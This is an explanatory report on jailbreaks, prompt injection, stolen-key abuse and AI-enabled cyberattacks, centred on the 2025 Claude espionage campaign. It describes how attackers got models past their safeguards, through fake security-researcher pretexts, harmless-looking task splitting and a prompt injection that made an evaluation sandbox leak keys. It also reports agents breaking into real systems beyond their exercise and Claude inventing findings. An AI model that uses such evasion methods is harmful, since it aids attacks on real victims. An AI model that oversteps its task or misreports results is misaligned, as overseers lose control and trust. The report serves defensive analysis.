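# Jailbreaks and AI-Enabled Cyberattacks: The Incidents So Far, the Threat They Show and How to Report Them

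## What is a jailbreak, and when does an attack that uses AI count as a security incident?

A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The term comes from smartphones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions from one's own device. People began using it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, soon after these became publicly available. Early jailbreaks mostly produced embarrassing text. They became more dangerous once models could write working code and operate computers, because a model that helps a programmer find a software flaw can also help an attacker find it.

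Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the company's model Claude to spy on other organisations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of the AI systems it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. People can read such events as warnings about future attacks or as security incidents in their own right. They may differ partly over the facts and partly because they use the terms loosely.

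### How a deployed model refuses

A provider is a company that runs a model and gives others access to it, and its safeguards are the measures it uses to stop misuse. Providers usually use several layers of safeguards because each one lets some misuse through.

The earliest safeguard is added during training. A model trained only on text from the internet will try to continue almost any request. The provider then trains it further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, until it tends to decline harmful requests. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that attackers can later target this training to recover the abilities it curbed. Refusal training mostly changes what the model tends to do and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, which is why jailbreaks are possible.

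A classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. By Anthropic's own measurement, its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. That is still about one attempt in 23, and attackers can try again. NIST notes that classifiers are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

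Harmful cybersecurity requests are hard for a classifier to identify because a defender testing her own network types much the same requests as an attacker. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the classifiers on Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, help sort cyber requests into those to allow, monitor or block, and that they allow many defensive and general IT tasks. Some requests that are useful to an attacker will therefore presumably get through without a jailbreak.

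Monitoring and bans address abuse after it happens. The provider logs what accounts do, looks for patterns of abuse and closes accounts whose owners appear malicious. Anthropic described such a setup in May 2025, with classifiers that act in real time and more powerful ones that run offline to catch what the first ones miss.

A jailbreak gets past the safeguards that act when a request is made, which are the model's training and any real-time classifiers, but not necessarily the monitoring. An attacker can therefore get what they wanted and still lose the account a day later, and how much the ban helps depends on what they already have. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks release only minor misbehaviour while others open up a wide range of harmful output, and that there is no agreed scale of severity, though it has published a draft of one. It has called universal jailbreaks, single methods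 that work across most harmful requests in a domain, the most concerning kind. With one of these, an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each step of a break-in, as they might with a narrower jailbreak.

### Ways round the safeguards that are not jailbreaks

Prompt injection is the term people most often confuse with jailbreaking. It means instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which turn the model against the person it works for. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. NIST traces the weakness to a basic fact of design: a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so a stranger's text can pass for the user's wishes. (NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user is the one typing the hostile instructions, which doesn't help the newcomer.)

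An attacker can also steal access to a model. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model through the key owner's account. If a thief copies the key, the owner is billed for the thief's use, and any ban falls on the owner's account. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks, lists several such thefts under the name "LLMjacking". The theft leaves the model's training and classifiers in place, but the thief can also try a jailbreak.

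Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider monitoring its use. The model's maker may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but NIST notes that someone who controls the weights (the numbers that make up the model) can retrain it to remove the refusals. In a 2026 article collected in the AI Incident Database, CyberScoop reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used open models against Taiwan's government.

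An attacker can also switch to a model that doesn't refuse. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One of its AI-generated summaries, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), describes a hacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek while Western platforms refused to help with the attacks. If the summary is right, the Western safeguards worked but did not prevent the attacks.

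These cases need different fixes. A provider can patch a jailbreak. An application's developer has to limit what a prompt injection can reach, and the owner of a stolen key has to cancel it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

### The stages of a break-in, and what an agent adds

Intrusions tend to follow the same course whatever tools the attacker uses. The attacker first does reconnaissance, finding out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then gains entry to one of those machines with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, and one that is public but still unpatched on some machines is called an n-day.

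The first machine an attacker compromises rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker next moves to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. This usually goes with account discovery, which means finding out which valid accounts exist on the network. The attacker then copies data out. The last stage is extortion, in which the attacker demands money to keep the data private or to unlock files they have encrypted. Spies generally skip extortion because they don't want the victim to know about the attack. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, maps the 2025 Claude campaign from reconnaissance to theft and lists no extortion.

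A chatbot can advise on every one of these stages, but it only produces text. A person has to copy the command, run it, make sense of the error message and ask a better question. This takes some skill and limits how fast the attack can proceed.

An AI agent is a model that runs tools and commands in a loop to reach a goal. The model issues a command, software runs it, the result goes back into the model, and the model issues the next command. The software around the model, called the agent framework, gives it tools and memory and divides the work when several agents share a job. An agent therefore types the commands for the attacker and makes many of the decisions about what to run next. An attacker can also run many agents at once. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth.

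The loop also removes the pause in which a person might catch a mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses an agent that had access to a machine and made changes that left the machine unusable. A chatbot could only have suggested those changes, and a person would have had to carry them out.

### How much of the attack did the AI carry out?

An AI-enabled attack is any cyberattack in which AI did part of the work. This covers everything from a phishing email spell-checked by AI to an AI agent acting on its own inside a bank's network, so the category needs to be divided into levels.

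In an assisted attack, a person carries out the intrusion and the AI helps by drafting an email, explaining a flaw or writing some of the code. In a semi-autonomous attack, an agent carries out whole stages while a person picks the targets and makes the key decisions. In an autonomous attack, the agent carries out every stage with no human decisions along the way, although a person may have launched it. These grades apply whether or not anyone intended the attack. *AI Hacking Incidents* sorts its entries into three similar grades.

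People disagree about where semi-autonomous attacks end and autonomous ones begin. The OECD's monitor lists the 2025 campaign as *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). But according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, which makes it semi-autonomous. The same article reports the company's figure that up to 90% of the work was automated, and says outside researchers were much more measured about what the campaign meant. The percentage of work automated can't settle the grade, because an agent might do 90% of the work while a person makes every important decision.

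*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a finer scale, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. It ranks systems from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (full autonomy) by whether they can plan, scan, exploit and mitigate by themselves. Level 4 systems can already do all four, but the paper reserves the word "autonomous" for Level 5, which it described as aspirational in mid-2025. Demonstrations that a system can perform each step are often mistaken for demonstrations that it can run without supervision.

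### Vulnerability, near miss, incident and harm

The NIS2 Directive, a European Union law on cybersecurity, already distinguishes between vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product or service that a threat can exploit, and it can exist before anyone exploits it. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but failed or was stopped before it compromised anything. Harm is what people and organisations suffer from an incident, such as lost money, exposed medical records or a hospital that can't admit patients.

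The OECD instead defines an AI incident by the harm it causes. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. This covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or of the legal obligations that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Use includes misuse, and harm to property includes financial loss. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

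The European and OECD definitions lead to different results in a fairly common situation. Suppose an intruder gets into a company's file server, reads some documents and leaves, and no loss ever comes to light. Under NIS2 that is an incident, because the documents lost their confidentiality. Under the OECD's definition it may be only a hazard, unless the exposure also breached a law that protects people's rights, such as a privacy law. The European definition is more practical for break-ins, because a victim can usually tell that somebody got in long before anyone can tell what harm it caused.

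### Four invented events

If someone posts a working jailbreak for a popular model on a forum and nobody ever uses it, the model has a vulnerability. There is also a hazard by the OECD's definition if the jailbreak unlocks something that could plausibly do damage. It isn't a near miss, because no attack was under way. The sensible response is to tell the model's maker, as with other software flaws. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Only the provider could confirm from its logs that nobody used the jailbreak, and there are no such logs for an open-weight model.

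If a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware (harmful software) but never uses it, the case is a "hazard". There is no victim, no system's integrity has been compromised, and there is no new vulnerability, because malware is not a flaw in anyone's product. The OECD monitor's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a real open-source hacking tool that has no reported harm but could plausibly cause harm in the future. If the criminal had sent the malware and a mail filter had caught it, that would have been a near miss, but here there is nothing to grade because no attack took place.

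Another criminal uses an AI agent to attack a small accounting firm. The agent gets in through an unpatched flaw and copies the clients' files. This is an incident, and it would have been one if the criminal had done it all by hand. The AI's role only affects the grade, which is semi-autonomous if the criminal approved steps along the way and autonomous otherwise. Exposing tax records very likely causes harm, so the event also counts as an incident under the OECD's definition. Deciding how many failures to record is harder. *Position* (2024), a proposed taxonomy for AI security incidents, separates general AI incidents from those in which an attacker manipulates an AI system. If the criminal jailbroke the model, this event belongs in both groups. The firm had a breach and the model provider's safeguard failed, so each might report only its own part.

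In the last case, a company gives an agent a security exercise against a practice target, and the agent leaves the exercise and breaks into a stranger's server to finish its task. This is still an incident, and an autonomous one, even though it involves no criminal and no jailbreak. The server's owner faces the same clean-up as if the break-in had been intended. The NIS2 definition does not require intent, and Perset and Aranda's covers malfunctions and even harm during development. The UK AI Security Institute took the same view in July 2026, when it "declared a security incident" over agents it was testing.

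### Incidents already, or only warnings?

A jailbreak and a security incident can each occur without the other. This affects how to test the claim that the events on record are early security incidents and not only warnings of future ones. Part of the claim is easy to establish, because any confirmed break-in is an incident under the European definition, and it is AI-enabled if AI did some of the work. That alone would make the claim true but not very informative. The stronger claim worth testing is that AI also changed what the attackers achieved, and that these incidents happen with models as people ordinarily get them, with safeguards on.

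The claim would be stronger if a victim, a government or an independent investigator confirmed that someone had compromised real systems, with logs or recovered files showing an agent carrying out the stages of the attack. Cases of attackers doing what they could not have done without AI, or not as fast, would be stronger evidence still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* draws a related distinction about loss of control over AI. It calls worrying behaviours that one might observe "indicators", and documented evidence that they are occurring in practice "indications". Even a long list of indicators would add little support to the claim.

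A case is weaker evidence when everything known about it comes from one company's account of its own product. An attack in which the AI only did what free tools already did is a real incident, but it shows little about AI. The UK AI Security Institute had given its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, and Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, concludes that the case is not evidence of ordinary production deployment. That seems right, and it limits what the case can show about the models customers use. The event was still an incident, and not only a warning, for the people and organisations it affected.

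Calling an attack "early" also implies that more will follow, which no single case can establish. That would take a count of attacks over several years, showing a rise that can't be explained by more people looking for them.

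## How do attackers get deployed models to help them?

Attackers often get help from a deployed model by asking it to do work it is meant to do. A security engineer testing her own company's network may type the same request as an intruder probing someone else's, and the model usually cannot check who owns the machines.

A provider could refuse all such requests, but then defenders would lose the help too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decides what to allow partly by scale and target. According to the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's public account of how it tested and safeguarded the model, users may ask for security education, debugging, and help while a person leads a search for flaws. They may not have an agent hunt for flaws over long stretches and chain them into attacks on other people's live systems. A user can get around these limits by lying about whose system it is, and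 the request will look much like a legitimate one.

### Cover stories and divided tasks

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, so a user who claims to have permission is often telling the truth. Attackers make the same claim falsely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, posed as a security researcher while using Gemini, Google's model. The group had Gemini analyse possible attacks on particular targets in the United States, and Google has since disabled the group's accounts. The spies in the 2025 Claude campaign and some lone intruders used similar pretexts.

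The claim works because a model can't confirm it from the conversation. The model could ask for a signed contract, but an attacker can forge one, and honest testers would soon tire of uploading theirs. Models can still refuse requests that come with a cover story. UNC795, another Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, and Google reports that the model did not comply when the group tried to make things its policies forbid. UNC795 kept using Gemini, presumably because the permitted help was useful.

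Attackers also divide harmful work into pieces that look harmless, so a model given only one piece has little reason to refuse it. Google's team found an example in HONESTCUE, a malware family it first saw in September 2025. While running, HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request for code, then uses that code to download and run more malware. Google concedes that the request is not malicious in itself and that people would be unlikely to class it as malicious without context.

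A provider can respond by judging a whole conversation or account instead of a single request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable released model, lists users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products as a threat. OpenAI now gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers risky. An attacker can still get around this by spreading the work over several companies' models, because no single provider sees all of it.

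OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that unlock only one task. It argues that serious help with an attack takes an agent dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. For example, if each of 50 steps has a 90% chance of getting through, all 50 get through in only about 0.5% of runs. But this assumes that one block ends the run. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, the effort grows roughly in line with the number of steps, which is much more manageable. Retries also give the provider more to notice, so the argument depends a good deal on how quickly the provider closes accounts.

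### Stolen keys, stolen accounts and fake resellers

Closing accounts works less well when the attacker is using someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a trade in stolen access. Thieves collect API keys and session tokens (the codes that keep a user logged in) that customers have left exposed in places such as public code and mobile apps. They often sell these through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who offer access to the models and replace keys as they run out. Several criminal groups are now after only stolen access to AI.

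A thief can resell a stolen key or use it. The thief's activity looks like the owner's, which helps the thief escape account monitoring. One hacktivist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing requests in with the owners' legitimate traffic. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One of the gang's break-ins took only hours, so weeks of access can be more than enough time for an attack.

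People who buy discounted access to a model can become victims themselves. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

The most ambitious case in Anthropic's report is GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor that had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It then attacked an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The actor used prompt injection, planting instructions that caused the sandbox to hand over the keys it held, including working keys for several providers' models. It then switched to the stolen keys to run its attacks, continuing against the vendor while starting on unrelated targets.

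In a follow-on campaign, GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days by repeating one approach that had worked, with small changes for each target. Its stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to do this, but Anthropic says that they all failed and that the stolen keys all came from customers' systems, not its own. No outsider has the logs to confirm this. The case still shows that even when a model's provider has good security, attackers can get in through the firms that test the model or build on it.

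### Jailbroken models for sale, and models with no provider

Some criminals sell access to models that are already jailbroken. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one such underground service, Xanthorox, which relies on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software that connects models to tools, although its sellers claim that it is an independent model. Buyers need no skill at jailbreaking, and a seller who finds a new method can use it for every customer. The false claim probably helps sales too, since a criminal might hesitate to send requests to a company that keeps logs. However, the provider of a commercial model can cut off the service's access.

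Microsoft sued a network of this kind, which it calls Storm-2139. In February 2025 its Digital Crimes Unit named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the network took customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, altered what those services would do and resold the access. Buyers also got instructions for making harmful content, such as sexual images of celebrities. A seller could offer hacking help in the same way, although this network was not for breaking into companies.

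No provider can cut off an attacker's access to an open-weight model. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Attackers still use closed models, partly because the best closed models are more capable.

Attackers do not seem to have had much success with the most heavily guarded models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or the related Mythos models, and the attackers in its September report used the company's older or smaller models. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic can only report what it detected, and Fable 5 had been available for only about nine weeks by the end of August.

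### How long do safeguards hold against experts?

The UK AI Security Institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the time this takes is a more useful measurement. Davies reported that the expert work needed to get past some models' safeguards rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, presumably the same comparison.

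Models have become harder to jailbreak, but the improvement is uneven. On a single model, the institute's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the gains to providers' effort, for example on separate classifiers, rather than to greater model capability. General capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097), so there is little reason to expect the next model to be harder to jailbreak unless its provider works on its resistance.

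The most detailed results on cyber requests concern OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a model from the first half of 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

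Jailbreaks also worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of OpenAI's next generation. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. Some kept working while an agent carried out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. But the testers had a large advantage over real attackers. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker has to guess why a request failed and may lose the account in the process. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks it received, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

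OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and further fixes reduced it to zero for that particular attack. A separate test of the monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples gives a better idea of the remaining gap. The system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones, probably in large part because cyber misuse looks more like ordinary work.

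*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares how well four providers' models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one with the same toolkit. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain and $24 for cyber alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a universal jailbreak also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

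FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the UK institute's because the two tests measured different things. FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and it held some attacks back, while the institute's experts could adapt to detailed feedback. A model can therefore resist the tricks that circulate on forums and still fail within a day against a skilled team that can see its defences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI warns that listing no universal jailbreak for a model does not certify it as secure.

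OpenAI reports a further improvement with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat because, according to the system card, other models wrote the fixed set of attack prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which lowers those models' scores. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training. The system card's jailbreak tests also leave out the production classifiers, so they understate how hard the deployed product is to jailbreak.

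### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its first statement, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day, the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

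The concern was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that Amazon's security team had told the White House about the jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release.

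Anthropic disputes how much the bypass mattered. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

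Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is meant to help settle disputes like this one. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, however easy it was to use. Scoring would still require judgment, because people disagree about what existing tools can already do.

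### Verified defenders, blocked requests and their costs

Providers have started to vet users as well as requests. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Those who qualify get more help with defensive tasks such as analysing malware and testing patches, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the riskiest kinds of request. Through Project Glasswing, which is more selective, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

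OpenAI is starting Astra with a small group of testers and then expanding a tier called Daybreak Blue. In its tests, this tier raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps the defenders who are admitted, but it also implies that the default settings were blocking some of the same legitimate work. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests that other users may make.

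Checking a user's identity guards against false cover stories better than questioning the user does, but criminals can defeat identity checks too. Anthropic describes how GTG-50020 ran a phishing scheme that captured victims' verified sessions as they completed a genuine identity check. The actor also built up a stock of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. A stolen account in a trusted-access programme would be worth more than an ordinary one because it has looser limits. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on extra account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models.

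Request-level blocking mostly inconveniences users outside these programmes. Anthropic deliberately gives its classifiers a safety margin, so they block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the suspension raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user still gets some kind of answer.

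OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including long agent tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for a developer using the API, the task stops. Neither company gave a figure for these false alarms when it announced the new safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether the protection justifies the disruption to legitimate work.

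The burden is also unevenly spread. A bank with a security department can apply for trusted access fairly easily, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library may not bother. OpenAI is also restricting access in countries it considers high-risk, which have defenders too. Attackers refused by one model can try another, and judging by FAR.AI's prices, this need not cost much. Strict blocking is therefore easiest to justify for abilities that no weaker model has. In June, Anthropic disputed whether Fable 5's bypass had exposed any such abilities.

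## What happened in the 2025 espionage campaign run largely by Claude?

In 2025 Anthropic reported two campaigns in which attackers used Claude to break into organisations' networks. A cybercriminal ran one for money. The other was the September espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic says AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in that campaign. Much of the later argument has been about what that figure means and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

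### An extortion campaign against 17 organisations

The extortion case came to light first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, reports that over about a month a cybercriminal used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The number of actual break-ins may be lower, because the full report calls the 17 "potentially" affected and Anthropic's shorter summary calls them targets.

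Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped in real time while the criminal was inside a network. It also rewrote hacking tools so that antivirus software would miss them. Instead of encrypting victims' files, the criminal stole them and threatened to publish them. Claude studied victims' financial records to work out how much each might pay, then wrote ransom notes to match. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher, according to Anthropic. Anthropic does not mention whether anyone paid.

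In November, Anthropic described the campaign it had reported in August as one in which humans were still "directing the operations". In August, it had emphasized that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. Both descriptions could be true if the criminal moved the attack along step by step and mostly accepted Claude's suggestions. The contrast between the two campaigns is partly a matter of wording. The clearer difference is that GTG-1002 built software to carry the work from one stage to the next, so a person only had to step in occasionally.

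### How Anthropic found the spies

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities in models, testified about it under oath that December, at a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that one of Anthropic's automated detection systems had triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. When a congressman asked why it had taken that long, Graham said the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the attack into parts that looked harmless and deceived the model about their purpose.

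Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The group had many accounts, so some may have stayed active for part of this time.

GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four. The attackers stole sensitive information in some of these intrusions. Anthropic told the newspaper that the US government had not been breached, but would not say whether the group had tried. Anthropic did not name any victims.

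Other coverage overstated the damage. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that 30 organisations were breached, but 30 was the number targeted.

### Who did what

The operators built a framework around Claude Code that broke each intrusion into small technical jobs, gave these to several instances of Claude and collected the results. They connected it to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

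Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did most of the work in the first phase, choosing the targets and persuading Claude to take part by posing as staff of legitimate security firms. Claude then did the reconnaissance almost alone. It examined several targets at once, kept track of each separately and catalogued hundreds of services running on their machines. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the victim's whole internal network and identified the most valuable systems.

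In the third phase, Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether an attack would work. It wrote up the results and waited for an operator to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords and certificates, worked out which systems each one opened and moved through the network. An operator reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

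Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, the theft of data. At one technology company it searched the databases, extracted records and sorted them by their likely value to an intelligence service. A person reviewed only the final choice of what to take. Claude also kept organised notes throughout the campaign, and Anthropic counts this note-taking as the sixth phase. The notes let operators resume after an interruption or pass the work on to colleagues.

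Anthropic says there is evidence that the group gave other teams lasting access to the victims' networks after the initial intrusions. If so, banning the group's Claude accounts would not have removed the spies from those networks, and the victims would have had to find and remove them.

### What does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

Anthropic has worded this figure in several ways. The full report gives it as a share of the "tactical work", Anthropic's summary post as a share of the whole campaign, and Graham's written testimony as a share of the campaign's tasks. These differ because choosing targets and building the framework are part of the campaign but not of the tactical work. "Tactical work" is the narrowest wording and the safest to use.

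Anthropic bases its estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At its peak, the group's framework made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) No person could have typed requests that fast, but ordinary scripts also work faster than people, so speed alone does not show how much of the work needed a model's judgment. Anthropic adds that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which fits a model sifting through stolen files better than one explaining things to a reader. Neither observation is enough to calculate a percentage, and the report does not show how Anthropic arrived at its estimate.

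It does include two timed examples, one of exploiting a flaw and one of emptying a database. They allow a rough check.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share if short times go together and long times go together | Widest possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2%–4.0% | 0.8%–14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0%–5.3% | 1.4%–14.3% |

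The operator probably accounted for about 3% to 5% of the combined time. Anthropic puts the human share of total effort several times higher, at 10% to 20%, so it was presumably not measuring time alone.

Anthropic's figure may be closer to a count of tasks. The exploitation example lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, and the database example lists nine and two, so Claude's shares are 87.5% and 82%. Both fall within Anthropic's range, though this may be a coincidence. The shares also depend on how finely the work is divided. The report groups Claude's 14 actions in the exploitation example into five tasks, and counting those instead would reduce Claude's share to 71%.

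Effort is harder to measure than time because an hour of Claude's work doesn't equal an hour of a person's. Claude might do a day's human work in that hour, or spend most of it waiting for a scan to finish. Another measure is how many people the same work would have taken. Graham's preliminary estimate is that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. That would put Claude's share at ten elevenths, or 91%, just above the top of Anthropic's range. The estimate is an informed guess, since nobody ran the same campaign with ten people.

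None of these measures reflects the importance of the operator's decisions, because an operator who spends two minutes approving a break-in decides whether it happens. The timed examples also leave out the work of building the framework. If, for illustration, that took one developer four weeks (160 hours), it would add more than five hours for each of 30 targets, far more than the operator spent on approvals in either example. The hours per target would fall if the group used the framework again.

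### Invented findings, ordinary tools and human approval

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The need for careful checking is hard to reconcile with the timed examples, because nobody can carefully verify up to four hours of technical work in ten minutes. The operators may have checked only the findings that mattered, or the examples may come from parts of the campaign that went smoothly. Anthropic did not give an error rate, so it is hard to tell how much these mistakes hindered the group or how many of the failed intrusions they explain.

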